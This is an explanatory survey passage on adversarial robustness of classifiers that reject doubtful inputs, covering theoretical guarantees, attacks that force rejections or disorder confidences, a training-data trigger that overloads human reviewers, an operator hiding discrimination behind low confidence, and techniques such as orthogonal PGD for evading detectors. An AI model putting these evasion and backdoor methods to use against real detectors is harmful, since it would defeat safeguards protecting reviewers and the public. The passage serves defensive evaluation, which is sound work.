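Extra computation after training can provably help a defender on at least one task. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, constructed a task in which every correct answer extends a long chain of calculations. Encryption hides the chain's current length from the model. An attacker can feed the model's answers back to it as new questions until the chain is longer than any that could have been computed during training. A fixed model then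 fails, but a defender who does more of the calculation after seeing the question can still answer. The proof depends on cryptographic assumptions, and the task is artificial, with many valid answers to each question. For image classifiers, Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation in which none of the defences that used extra computation on each input improved on fixed networks.

Some limits on classifiers also apply to detectors. Tsipras and colleagues proved that on certain tasks, any classifier with high clean accuracy must have low robust accuracy. By Tramèr's theorem, a detector with equally high clean accuracy on those tasks must have low robust accuracy with detection at twice the distance. Tramèr's paper prints half the distance, but twice is what follows from the theorem. Proofs that a robust classifier would take too long to train do not extend to detectors, because a fast detector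 implies only that a slow robust classifier exists.

The factor of two is a real advantage for rejection. Suppose a clean frog and a clean cat are 10 steps apart on the line. A classifier must switch from "frog" to "cat" somewhere between them, so it can't withstand changes of more than 5 steps for both images. A detector that accepts only those two exact images withstands any change of less than 10 steps, though it would be useless in practice.

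The theorem does not cover adversarial patches, where the attacker may change one connected area of an image as much as they like. If the attacker alters a small square in the top left corner and the search alters another in the bottom right, the result differs from the original in two distant places. No small patch covers both, so the triangle inequality fails. The argument works only if the detector withstands two patches at once, in which case it yields a classifier that withstands one.

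### A learner that sees the test inputs

Other proofs show that rejection can give guarantees that classification alone cannot. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker submit any inputs, however different from the training data. The learner receives labelled training examples and the whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before deciding which test inputs to reject.

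Their simplest example is a rule that labels numbers inside some interval positive and all others negative. If the training data has positives from 3 to 7 and its nearest negatives are at 1 and 9, the ends of the interval must lie between 1 and 3 and between 7 and 9. A learner that rejects numbers in those two gaps makes no mistakes. If all the training examples are negative, the interval could lie in any gap between them. The learner can't reject every gap, because it would then reject ordinary inputs too. But if it has access to the test batch, it can reject any gap that contains suspiciously many test inputs and label everything else negative. An attacker who wants to cause many mistakes has to put many inputs in the gap that contains the interval, which leads the learner to reject that gap.

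Goldwasser and colleagues generalise this in an algorithm called Rejectron:

1. Choose a rule h that fits all the training examples.
2. Look for another rule that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share e of the test inputs still accepted, counted as a share of the whole batch.
3. Reject all inputs on which the two rules disagree, and repeat until no such rule is left.

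The true rule also fits the training examples, so it is one of the candidates in step 2. If the accepted inputs that h misclassifies made up more than a share e of the batch, the search would not have stopped. Rejectron never rejects a training example, and unaltered test inputs come from the same source, so it rejects few of them.

The guarantee depends on the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible a set of rules is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. Intervals have a VC dimension of 2, because no interval can contain the outer two of three points without the middle one. With n training examples and n test inputs, the share of mistakes in the batch and the share of natural inputs that the learner would reject are both, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

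√( (2d/n) · log₂ 2n ) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

For intervals with 100,000 examples of each kind and δ = 1%, the bound is about 2.7%. With 50,000 of each, it exceeds 100% once the VC dimension d is above about 1,500, and large neural networks have much higher VC dimensions. Goldwasser and colleagues also prove that some sets of rules require an error of order √(d/n), compared with about d/n for ordinary learning without an attacker. Ignoring constants and logarithms, reaching 1% error therefore takes about 10,000 examples per unit of d instead of 100.

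Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, get closer to the ordinary rate by charging a fixed cost α for every rejection and 1 for every mistake. Their algorithm considers all the rules that fit the training data and chooses its rejections so that the worst of those rules would cost as little as possible. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average cost is at most

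α × (share of test inputs altered) + (2d log₂ 2n + log₂(1/δ)) / n

The learner isn't told which inputs the attacker altered, but it gets the same guarantee as if it rejected exactly those. If a rejection has a loss of 0.1 and the attacker alters 10% of the inputs, the bound for the interval example is about 0.011. If the attacker alters every input, as in most tests of robust classifiers, the bound is slightly above 0.1, and the learner could do as well by rejecting everything.

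Both algorithms need a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors on any given dataset. Researchers can substitute a trained neural network, but then they lose the guarantee. *Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Goldwasser and colleagues' method did poorly with deep networks under a strong attack designed for learners that see the test inputs.

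Palumbo and colleagues return to small perturbations, but their learner still sees the test batch. In theory, it uses Tramèr's second construction and rejects any input within ε/3 of a decision boundary. Its guarantee against changes of ε requires that some classifier makes no mistakes under changes of 2ε/3. An earlier guarantee for learners that see the test inputs but can't reject requires a classifier that withstands changes of 2ε, three times as large. However, the new learner may fail to find such a classifier even if one exists. A practical version scored 73.9% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with 66.6% for the best ordinary classifier they cite. Bartoldson and colleagues' network now gets almost the same score without rejecting anything or seeing the test batch, although it trained on 300 million extra synthetic images.

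### Inputs injected into a sequence

*Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (2023) studies a learner that must decide on each input as it arrives. Inputs come from a fixed source, but an attacker can insert any others among them. The learner predicts a label or abstains, then sees the true label, but never finds out which inputs the attacker inserted. It is penalised for every wrong prediction and for abstaining on inputs the attacker didn't insert.

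Allowing a learner to abstain can greatly reduce its errors. Suppose the true label is positive above some threshold, and the attacker knows the threshold. The attacker can keep submitting the midpoint of the range in which the threshold could still lie. If the threshold was chosen at random, a learner that has to answer can only guess each label, so it is wrong half the time. But the range soon contains almost no natural inputs, and a learner that knows their distribution can tell when this happens. If it can abstain, it can then do so on every input in the range and rarely reject a natural one.

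Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake—Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, give the best bound for a known source. Their learner keeps a score for how much uncertainty remains among the rules that fit the labels so far. It predicts only when a mistake would cut this score by at least a quarter. Over T inputs the score starts below (1 + T)ᵈ and never falls below 1, so the number of mistakes is at most

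d · log(1 + T) / log(4/3)

With d = 1 and a million inputs, this is 48 mistakes, and the learner wrongly abstains on at most two natural inputs on average.

*Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* (Edelman and Goel, February 2026) proves that a learner that doesn't know the source does much worse. The proof divides a sequence of T inputs into about √T blocks, only one of which is natural, and the learner can't tell which. In each block, one of about √T possible inputs is positive and the rest are negative. An abstention has about a 1 in √T chance of being penalized, and a prediction has a similar chance of being wrong. The expected total of wrong predictions and penalized abstentions is therefore of order √T, even for rules with a VC dimension of 1. For a million inputs, that is about 1,000, ignoring constants.

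Edelman and Goel also give a learner for rules that divide a plane with a straight line. Its total error grows roughly as T^(2/3), or about 10,000 for a million inputs. In November, Blanchard and colleagues improved on this for attackers who fix their insertions in advance. For any class of rules with VC dimension d, a learner can limit itself to about Tᵃ mistakes and d · T¹⁻ᵃ wrongful abstentions, for any a from 0 up to but not including 1. No learner can do better in general. With d = 1, a million inputs and a = 1/3, this gives about 100 mistakes and 10,000 wrongful abstentions.

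### Why these guarantees don't contradict Tramèr

The positive results rest on different assumptions from Tramèr's theorem.

| Work | Allowed inputs | True class of an altered input | What the learner sees | How failures count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr | Within ε of a clean input | The clean input's class | Each input alone | Worst case for each input |
| Goldwasser and colleagues; Kalai and Kanade | Any | The class the true rule gives it | The whole unlabelled test batch | Average over the batch |
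| Palumbo and colleagues | Within ε of a clean input | The clean input's class | The whole unlabelled test batch | Average over the batch |
| Edelman and Goel; Blanchard and colleagues | Any | The class the true rule gives it | Past inputs with their true labels | Total over the sequence |

The third column shows how guarantees against any input are possible. If an attacker replaces a picture of a frog with a photograph of a cat, Goldwasser and colleagues count the answer "cat" as correct, whereas Tramèr's definition counts it as a mistake because the allowed changes are supposed to be too small to alter the class.

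Tramèr's construction also assumes that the detector stays the same while the classifier searches for an accepted input. A learner that adapts to its test batch may change which inputs it accepts when the search adds inputs to that batch. Most deployed image classifiers have no such batch and don't learn the true class after each answer, so Tramèr's assumptions describe them better.

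## How can an attacker turn rejection against its owner?

In practice, a person or a slower system has to deal with every rejected input, so an attacker can do damage by causing rejections, without causing any wrong answers. Most of the measures so far leave out this damage because they count the rejection of an altered input as harmless.

### Forcing a rejection

An attacker who wants the system to refuse a valid input looks for a small change that makes the network unsure:

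minimise max over k of p_k(x′), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The attack succeeds once the largest probability is below the threshold τ, and the attacker doesn't need to know the true class. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* calls this an under-confidence attack. Its example is a system that uses a model's uncertainty to decide whether a patient's clinical data are sufficient for a diagnosis. Someone with no medical knowledge could alter the data to make them seem insufficient.

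If τ is above 50%, any budget that allows an accepted mistake also allows a forced rejection. For example, an attacker might alter a picture that the system accepts as a frog so that the system accepts it as a cat. The straight line between the original and the altered version has to cross a decision boundary, where no class can have more than 50%, so the system rejects the image there.

With two classes, forcing a rejection takes a smaller change in the logit margin than causing an accepted mistake. If the image starts with a margin m and the threshold corresponds to a margin m_τ, the attacker has to lower the margin by m − m_τ to force a rejection and by m + m_τ to cause an accepted mistake. An image classified as a frog with 99.9% confidence has a margin of 6.9. With τ at 90%, the attacker has to lower the margin by 4.7 for a rejection and by 9.1 for an accepted mistake. With τ at 99%,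 the figures are 2.3 and 11.5. Raising the threshold reduces the change needed for a rejection by the same amount that it increases the change needed for an accepted mistake.

Suppose a system receives 100,000 images a day and its reviewers can handle 1,000 of them. It normally rejects 800. An attacker then starts submitting another 1,000 a day, altered so that the system rejects them. The reviewers now receive 1,800 images a day, so the backlog grows by 800 a day. After a week 5,600 images are waiting, which is more than five days' work, and genuine users' images are in the same queue. The owner could shorten the queue by lowering τ, but that would let more wrong answers through, which may be what the attacker wanted.

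Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, give a simple formula for the cost. If the system rejects a share a of its inputs, then

average cost per input = cost of the model + a × cost of the fallback

They estimate that a person takes about a thousand times as long as a network. If the network takes 5 milliseconds and the person takes 5 seconds, the average time per input is 55 milliseconds when 1% of inputs are rejected and about 5 seconds when all of them are. One of their examples is an app store that scans submissions for malware and sends doubtful ones to human reviewers. An attacker who hides a trigger in a widely used software library could overwhelm the reviewers and delay everyone's updates.

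Lorenz and colleagues forced rejections by tampering with the training data. Their system rejects an answer unless a certifier can prove that no small change to the image would alter it. They added 1% more images, each with a small white square in the corner and a random label, so the network couldn't learn a stable answer for images with the square. For one adversarially trained digit network with a perturbation budget of 0.02, the certifier succeeded on 91.5% of ordinary digits but only 15.7% of those with the square. An owner who tested the network on ordinary digits would have seen almost no difference, since the rate without tampering was 92.1%.

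Some systems send inputs to one of several experts when the model isn't the best one to answer, so an attacker can try to control which expert receives them. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, point out that an expert who is paid per case could profit from extra referrals. They tested a system for CIFAR-100 with three simulated experts, one of which could recognise only a few of the categories. Altering the images to disrupt the routing lowered accuracy from 72.8% to 17.2%, and altering them to reach the weak expert lowered it to 13.4%. A routing method trained to resist these attacks kept accuracy at 49.8% and 64.8% respectively, but its accuracy on clean images was only 67.0%.

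*When In Doubt, Abstain* (2025) analyses a simple game in which people adapt to a classifier with a single threshold. In this game, an owner who chooses the rejection rule optimally does at least as well as one who can't reject, however large the penalty for rejecting, because the owner could always choose never to reject. But choosing optimally requires anticipating how people will respond, which an owner who sets τ using only clean images hasn't done.

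### Charging more for needless rejections

If a system rejects a barely altered frog, it has probably refused an image it could have classified. Rejecting a heavily altered one may be the best it can do. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen and colleagues therefore let the cost of a rejection depend on r, the size of the change. One of their cost functions is a ramp:

ℓ(r) = (1 − r/ε)²

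Rejecting a clean image gives a loss of 1, the same as a mistake. With a budget of 8/255, the loss is 0.56 for rejecting an image altered by 2/255 and 0.06 for rejecting one altered by 6/255. Another version, the step loss, is 1 for rejecting images altered by up to a fixed fraction of the budget and 0 for rejecting those altered by more. For each image, the attacker chooses the allowed change that gives the highest loss, whether it causes an accepted mistake or a rejection. The total robust loss is the average of these highest losses across images.

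CCAT, the training method of Stutz and colleagues, shows why the size of the change matters. On MNIST with a budget of 0.4, it did far better than standard adversarial training and rejected only 1.8% of clean digits. But an attacker could make it reject 99.3% of the digits without changing any pixel by more than 0.02, a twentieth of the budget.

Chen and colleagues propose rejecting an input if PGD can change the network's answer within a small radius, rather than if confidence falls below a threshold. Their rule is a practical version of Tramèr's slow detector, with PGD in place of an exhaustive search and a much smaller radius, about 1.4/255 on CIFAR-10. They chose the radius so that the system would reject about 5% of correctly classified clean images.

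This rule can avoid needless rejections. Suppose the budget is 8 steps of 1/255, every clean image is at least 6 steps from the decision boundary, and the system rejects anything within 2 steps of the boundary. An attacker who moves an image by less than 4 steps can't get it rejected. An attacker who uses all 8 steps can push it at most 2 steps past the boundary, where the system still rejects it.

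Their adaptive attacks take the extra search into account. Let T(x′) be the image where the system's own PGD search ends. To cause an accepted mistake, the attacker needs the same wrong class k to lead at both x′ and T(x′):

maximise log p_k(x′) + log p_k(T(x′))

To force a rejection, the attacker wants the two answers to differ:

maximise log p_k(x′) − log p_k(T(x′))

An attacker can also just lower the network's confidence at x′, which was often the stronger attack. The next table gives the total robust loss (lower is better) for budgets of 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. The confidence threshold and the disagreement rule both use networks with standard adversarial training.

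| Test set | System | Only rejecting clean images costs | Rejections within 5% of the budget cost 1 | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Confidence threshold | 0.084 | 0.085 | 0.097 |
| MNIST | CCAT | 0.168 | 0.926 | 0.945 |
| MNIST | Disagreement rule | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.133 |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence threshold | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.507 |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 0.723 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| CIFAR-10 | Disagreement rule | 0.433 | 0.433 | 0.443 |

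The disagreement rule did best except under the ramp on MNIST, where it rejected many digits with larger changes. It is also slower, because each CIFAR-10 image needs ten extra forward and backward passes through the network.

The total robust loss is a poor measure of how much work an attacker could create for a review team, because a heavily altered image takes as long to review as a slightly altered one. On MNIST, when rejecting an altered image did not count as a failure, a version of the disagreement rule built on TRADES failed on 4.2% of digits, and a TRADES network with a confidence threshold failed on 6.0%. When any rejection within the full budget counted as a failure, the disagreement rule failed on at least 99.6%. For about 95% of digits, then, the attacks found no mistake that the rule accepted but could force a rejection. The disagreement rule therefore prevents more mistakes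 than a threshold, but it lets an attacker send almost any digit to the reviewers.

### Disordering the confidences

An attacker can also leave every answer unchanged and alter only the confidences. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, do this with a single gradient:

1. Calculate how the network's confidence in its answer changes with each pixel value, and keep only the signs.
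2. If the answer is right, move every pixel value by a fixed step in the direction that lowers confidence. If it is wrong, move them the other way.
3. If the network's answer changes, halve the step and try again, up to 15 times. If no step works, leave the image alone.

Suppose a system with a confidence threshold of 80% classifies two images, one correctly with 85% confidence and one wrongly with 70%. It accepts only the correct answer. If the attack changes the confidences to 75% and 88% respectively, the system accepts only the wrong answer. The network still classifies one of the two images correctly, and the system still rejects one, so an owner who monitors the network's accuracy and the rejection rate sees no change.

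Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage on ImageNet as the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all shares of answers accepted, from none to all. The table shows the results for a step of 0.005, or about 1.3/255, when the attacker knows the network. The last two columns follow from each network's overall error rate e. Random confidences would give an average of e, and confidences that ranked every mistake above every right answer would give e + e · ln(1/e).

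| Source of confidence | Network | Before attack | After attack | Random order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | EfficientNet-B0 | 6.9% | 55.3% | 22.3% | 55.8% |
| Ensemble of ten networks | ResNet-50 | 6.3% | 51.1% | 22.2% | 55.6% |
| Dropout, 30 runs | MobileNetV2 | 9.5% | 62.3% | 28.3% | 64.0% |

Galil and El-Yaniv describe the strongest attack on EfficientNet inconsistently. In their introduction, they write that about 20% of the network's most confident predictions are wrong, but in the caption of their graph, they write that almost all of the most confident 20% are wrong. The table supports the caption, because its figure of 55.3% is almost the worst average possible for this network, whereas random confidences would give an error rate of about 20% among the most confident answers.

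With a step of 0.0005, the average for EfficientNet was 29.2%, already worse than random. That step is about an eighth of the smallest difference an 8-bit image file can store, so saving the image would mostly erase the change. The attacker would need access to the pixel values after the system has loaded them. Attackers who could see only the network's answers, and took their gradients from ten other networks, needed larger steps. They raised the average to 18.5% with a step of 0.005 and to 30.1% with a step of 0.05.

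The attack also worked on SelectiveNet, a network with a separate output trained to decide what to reject. One version accepted 77.8% of CIFAR-10 images and misclassified 0.67% of those. Under attack, with the threshold adjusted to accept the same share, the error rate among accepted images rose to 8.3%. The network misclassified 6.46% of all images, which is equal to 8.3% of the number accepted, so the attack got practically every mistake accepted.

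Galil and El-Yaniv conclude that standard adversarial training gives little protection. They base this on one network trained with AdvProp, a method that uses attacked images to improve ordinary recognition, so their result is weak evidence about networks trained as Mądry and colleagues proposed.

The attacker needs to know which answers are right for this attack, perhaps from a more accurate model, but some attackers can cause harm without knowing. Galil and El-Yaniv give the example of a lender that approves the applicants its model is most confident will repay. An attacker who wants to bankrupt the lender can raise the model's confidence in every "approve" and lower it in every "refuse". The model's answers stay as accurate as before, but the lender chooses worse borrowers.

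### When the operator is the adversary

The institution that runs a classifier may itself misuse rejection. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, imagine a lender that wants to turn away certain applicants without openly refusing them. It lowers its model's confidence on those applicants, then cites the uncertainty as a reason for a long review or burdensome demands. The practice looks like caution to regulators, who see fewer refusals.

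Their attack, Mirage, trains the model normally on everyone outside the targeted group. Inside the group, it trains the model towards nearly equal probabilities that still slightly favour the right answer. With C classes and a small bias b, the targets are

right class: b + (1 − b)/C; every other class: (1 − b)/C

With two classes and b = 0.2, the right answer gets 60% and the other gets 40%. A threshold of 70% would reject nearly everyone in the group, even though the model's top answer is usually correct. The last column below shows the gap, in percentage points, between accuracy and confidence among answers at Mirage's target confidence level.

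| Task | Targeted group | Share of data | Overall accuracy, before / after | Accuracy in group, before / after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan repayment | Under 35, credit score below 600, home-improvement loan | 2.2% | 91.7% / 91.8% | 93.6% / 93.7% | 11 |
| Income | Married, in professional specialty jobs | 8.4% | 85.0% / 84.9% | 76.3% / 76.3% | 9 |
| Age from a photograph | White men | 22.9% | 56.9% / 57.0% | 61.7% / 61.8% | 33 |

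An audit of accuracy would find nothing, but the gap gives Mirage away. If a model is well calibrated, about 60% of the answers with 60% confidence should be right, and Mirage makes the model right much more often than that. Rabanser and colleagues propose a check based on zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party prove a statement without revealing anything else:

1. The operator commits cryptographically to a model, so that it can't substitute another one during the audit.
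2. For each person in a reference dataset, it proves that the reported probabilities came from that model.
3. It proves that it has grouped the answers by confidence and compared accuracy with average confidence in each group.
4. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below an agreed tolerance.

Rabanser and colleagues show how to build a network that adds chosen amounts to the logits in one region of the input space and behaves identically everywhere else. Proving step 2 alone would not be enough, because an operator could run such a network honestly.

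The check works only if the reference data include enough people from the targeted group. Models can also be badly calibrated by accident, so a failed audit is a reason to investigate but doesn't establish abuse. The proof took 0.42 seconds per person for the loan model, or about seven minutes for 1,000 people. The estimate for the age model was 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes per photograph, so 1,000 photographs would take nearly four days.

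An audit that compares average confidence with average accuracy can also miss a targeted group. Suppose a model is 60% confident in its predictions for 500 people, and it is right about 94% of the 100 who are targeted and 52% of the other 400. Its average accuracy is 60.4%, so the auditor finds no problem. Auditing each group separately would reveal the gap, but the auditor has to know which groups to examine.

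### What the owner has to measure

An owner who relies on human review needs to know the highest rejection rate an attacker can force within the full budget, and whether the reviewers could handle it. In the earlier example, 200 extra rejections a day were enough to fill the queue, so the owner also needs to track how many rejections come from each sender.

The owner has to judge the system by the error rate among accepted answers instead of overall accuracy, and can estimate that rate by regularly checking a random sample of accepted answers against the truth. Before deployment, the owner can also measure how many inputs the system could still answer under attack at a tolerable error rate. Sournac and colleagues did this for three strong adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10. To keep the error rate at 5% under AutoAttack, the systems could accept only 18% to 26% of images, which would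 leave at least 74% for reviewers.

Rejection rates and the accuracy of withheld answers also need to be compared across groups of people. In the loan data, the model was right about 93.7% of the targeted applicants and 91.8% of applicants overall, so a lender would have trouble explaining why it rejected most of the targeted group for low confidence.

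## Why do tests so often overrate rejection defences?

If an attack is weak, the error rate measured under it will be too low. Tramèr and colleagues estimate that almost no papers on defences included an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did by 2020. Yet when they examined 13 defences from leading conferences, most of which had passed adaptive tests, they used well-known tools to greatly reduce the accuracy of every one. Many of the original tests had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without fitting it to the new one.

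### Attacks that ignore the detector

Testing with an attack that ignores the detector can make a defence look too strong, and it can also rank two defences in the wrong order. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) propose a detector that compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones. It combines two statistics, one measuring how widely the images' features are spread and the other measuring how the features respond to random noise. The table shows how often each statistic flagged a batch of ten attacked CIFAR-10 images, with thresholds set to give a false alarm on 5% of clean batches.

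| Statistic | PGD that ignores the statistic | PGD that also minimises the statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of features | 100% | 18.6% |
| Response to noise | 48.6% | 38.8% |
| Both combined | 100% | 81.8% |

The spread of features is twice as good a signal as the response to noise when tested with ordinary PGD, but half as good against an attacker who knows about the detector. A designer who tested only with ordinary PGD would therefore have kept the wrong signal.

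### Averages over thresholds nobody would use

The AUROC covers every possible threshold, including those that reject most clean images, but a working system uses only one, and its owner can rarely tolerate rejecting more than a few per cent of clean inputs.

In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network, the verifier, to check a classifier's answers. The system rejects an image if the verifier gives the classifier's answer too low a probability. Under one attack on SVHN, the verifier had an AUROC of 71.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. But at a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images, it caught only 2.4% of the attacked ones, about half as many as rejecting 5% of all images at random would have caught.

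Suppose every attacked image looks more suspicious than 70 out of 100 clean images and less suspicious than the other 30. The AUROC is then 70%, but any threshold that catches the attacks also rejects those 30 clean images. A threshold that rejects only the five most suspicious clean images catches no attacks.

Some papers report the share of clean images that a detector rejects when its threshold is set to catch 95% of attacks. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports this measure alongside the AUROC. The measure describes a single threshold, but an owner couldn't set that threshold in practice because it depends on the attack. The owner can calibrate on clean images but doesn't know what the next attacker will do.

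### Stopping the search too early

A gradient search that fails from one starting point may succeed from another, so a test that reports only the best single run can understate the error. Against Stutz and colleagues' confidence-calibrated network on SVHN, the best single run found an error of 23.6%, while all 84 runs together found 39.1%.

The gap arises because different runs fool the network on different images. If two runs each fool it on 240 of 1,000 images, and 100 of those images are the same, an attacker who tries both succeeds on 380, or 38%. Reporting either the best run or the average run would give a success rate of only 24%.

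Restarts matter most when each run has a low chance of success. If each independent run has a 5% chance of finding a mistake on a given image, ten runs find one 40% of the time and 50 runs find one 92% of the time. Stutz and colleagues allowed up to 50 restarts and 5,000 steps per attack. No fixed number is always enough, but if the error is still rising at the last restart, the search has stopped too soon.

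### Losses that work against each other

An attacker who has to fool a classifier and evade a separate detector usually minimises a weighted sum, L + λ · s, where L is low when the classifier predicts the attacker's chosen wrong class and s is the detector's score. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, describe a common failure they call perturbation waste, in which the search keeps lowering s long after the detector would accept the image, and uses up the allowed change to the image while the classifier is still right.

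Suppose an image has only two pixel values, the gradient of L is (2, 1) and the gradient of s is (−20, 0). The attacker can reduce L by lowering both values, but has to raise the first to reduce s. With λ = 1 the gradients add up to (−18, 1), so the attack raises the first value sharply and L rises. With λ = 0.1 the first entries cancel, and the attack lowers L by lowering the second value. But the gradients change as the image moves, so a λ that works at the start may not work later. If the gradients were (2, 1) and (−2, −1), they would cancel completely at λ = 1 and the image wouldn't move at all, which a tester could mistake for robustness.

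Bryniarski and colleagues first remove λ. At each step, their selective attack follows the gradient of L if the classifier does not yet output the attacker's target class, and the gradient of s otherwise. No step is therefore aimed at a condition the image already meets. However, when the two gradients point in nearly opposite directions, each step tends to undo the one before.

Orthogonal projected gradient descent deals with this by removing the part of one gradient that lies along the other. While the classifier isn't yet fooled, the attack follows

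∇L − ( (∇L · ∇s) / ‖∇s‖² ) ∇s

In the example, ∇L · ∇s is −40 and ‖∇s‖² is 400, so the result is (2, 1) − (2, 0) = (0, 1). The attack therefore lowers only the second value, which reduces L and, for a small step, leaves s unchanged. Once the classifier is fooled, the attack reduces s and leaves L unchanged in the same way. If the two gradients were exactly opposite, the result would be zero and the attack would have no direction to move in, but that is unlikely with thousands of pixel values.

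Bryniarski and colleagues tested both attacks on four published detectors. The honeypot defence plants patterns in the network that lure attackers into making recognisable changes. Dense layer analysis checks for unusual activity inside the network. The sensitivity detector compares the network's output with that of a second network that is given a transformed image, and the steganalysis detector checks for disturbed relations between neighbouring pixels. The table gives the share of attacks, at an L∞ budget of 0.01, that produced a chosen wrong class and evaded the detector when its threshold was set to reject 5% of clean images.

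| Detector | Original test | Selective attack | Orthogonal attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot | 2% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Dense layer analysis | at most 13% | 83% | 37.4% |
| Sensitivity | at most 9% | 91.1% | 93.1% |
| Steganalysis | 3% | – | 98.8% |

At the more common budget of 0.031, the orthogonal attack succeeded every time against all four defences. The honeypot detector had an AUROC of 99.4% against the fast gradient sign method, so a high AUROC against one attack can be poor evidence of robustness to another. The steganalysis result is less direct than the others because Bryniarski and colleagues replaced part of that detector with a small neural network.

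The orthogonal attack did much worse than the selective one against dense layer analysis, so a defence that survives the orthogonal attack hasn't necessarily passed a strong test. Bryniarski and colleagues warn against applying their method blindly.

An attack can fail because its loss measures the wrong thing, even if the loss terms are well balanced. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack, and they found many tests that used inconsistent losses. Cross-entropy is inconsistent against a confidence threshold because the system may reject even the image that maximises it.

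### Two conditions that seemed to exclude each other

One of the 13 defences, *Turning a Weakness into a Strength* by Hu and colleagues (2019), accepts an image only if it passes two tests. The network's confidence has to stay high when random noise is added to the image, and a gradient attack has to change the answer quickly, which indicates that a decision boundary is close. Natural images tend to pass both tests, and Hu and colleagues assumed that adversarial examples could not. They reasoned that an image moved just past the boundary would fail the first test because noise would push it back, and that an image moved much further would fail the second because the boundary would be too far away.

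Tramèr and colleagues started with a very confident adversarial example, which resisted noise but was too far from the boundary, and searched along the straight line between it and the original image. Partway along, they found images that passed both tests and were still misclassified. This search needs no λ because a single number, the position on the line, controls both conditions.

The assumption was doubtful from the start, because natural images are already both stable under random noise and close to a boundary in the direction an attacker would choose. Random noise moves the logits far less than an attack of the same size, so an image can easily have both properties, even if it is misclassified.

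### Detectors proposed in 2026

Several detectors published between May and November 2026 show how much testing has improved. The earliest, SAEgis, comes from *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026). It detects attacks on vision-language models, which take both images and text, by counting the attack-related internal features that an image activates. GeoDetect protects similar models by measuring how far an image's internal representation is from those of clean images.

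| Detector | Month | Attack included the detector's score? | Budget | Threshold rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAEgis, three layers | May | No | Not given in the main text | Reject 2% of clean images | Caught 91–100% of attacked images |
| USAD | June | Yes | 4/255 | False alarm on 5% of clean batches | Caught 82% of batches of 10, and all batches of 30 or more |
| GeoDetect | July | Yes | L∞ 8/255 | None in the adaptive test | AUROC of 32–95% |
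| Verifier | November | Yes | L∞ 8/255 | Reject about 5% of clean images | 51–57% of successful attacks got through |
| Verifier | November | Yes | L2 3.0 | Reject about 5% of clean images | 38–96% of successful attacks got through |

The SAEgis figures don't show what would happen if an attacker tried to avoid activating those features. SAEgis's threshold rule is sensible, since it uses only clean images, but the threshold it sets depends on the kind of image. When a threshold set on medical images was applied to ordinary photographs, the detector caught every attack, but its precision fell to 81.9%. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, that means it rejected about 22% of the clean ones instead of 2%.

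USAD's result is strong, but it applies to batches made up entirely of attacked images. When only 10 images in a batch of 50 were attacked, the detector flagged the batch 35% of the time, even though the attack was not designed to evade it. An attacker could therefore hide among ordinary users. The adaptive attack also combined the classifier's loss with the detector's score, so a selective or orthogonal attack might do better.

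The adaptive attack used to test GeoDetect probably didn't work properly on one model. Including the detector's score in the attack raised the detector's AUROC from 74.3% to 89.8%. An attacker who knows about a detector can always use an attack that ignores it, so this knowledge should never make the detector look better. The detector's settings also differed between the two tests, which may explain part of the rise. For another model, including the score lowered the AUROC from 99.4% to 31.6%, which is worse than guessing, but Hasanebrahimi and colleagues still conclude that the detector "continues to reliably distinguish adversarial from clean samples".

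Vashagh and Razavi-Far ran the most informative of these tests. They attacked each detector through its own score, fixed the threshold using clean images and reported how many attacks got through. A plain softmax confidence threshold tested this way let through 97% to 99.9% of attacks. The verifier did far better because they had trained it on attacks against itself. Without that training, it let through 99.8%.

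Their results also allow a rough comparison with adversarial training. The classifier was right on 93% of clean CIFAR-10 images, and attacks within the L∞ budget got past both networks on at least 55% of those. Robust accuracy with detection was therefore at most about 42%. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* reports 47.6% for standard adversarial training at the same budget, without rejecting anything. The networks and attacks differ, but the verifier had the easier test because each attack aimed at a single wrong class. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues had also found that many defences that added something to adversarial training were less robust than adversarial training alone.

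About 95% of the L2 attacks got through on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, compared with 38% on STL-10. Image size probably explains much of the difference. STL-10 images are 96 by 96 pixels, nine times as many pixels as in the other two datasets, so the same L2 budget allows a much smaller change per pixel.

*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) describes a related detector that can be moved from one classifier to another without full retraining. Its tests include four attacks that target the detector, but the main comparison is an AUROC averaged over many settings, so an owner can't tell from it how many attacks would get through.

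### Can AI agents break defences by themselves?

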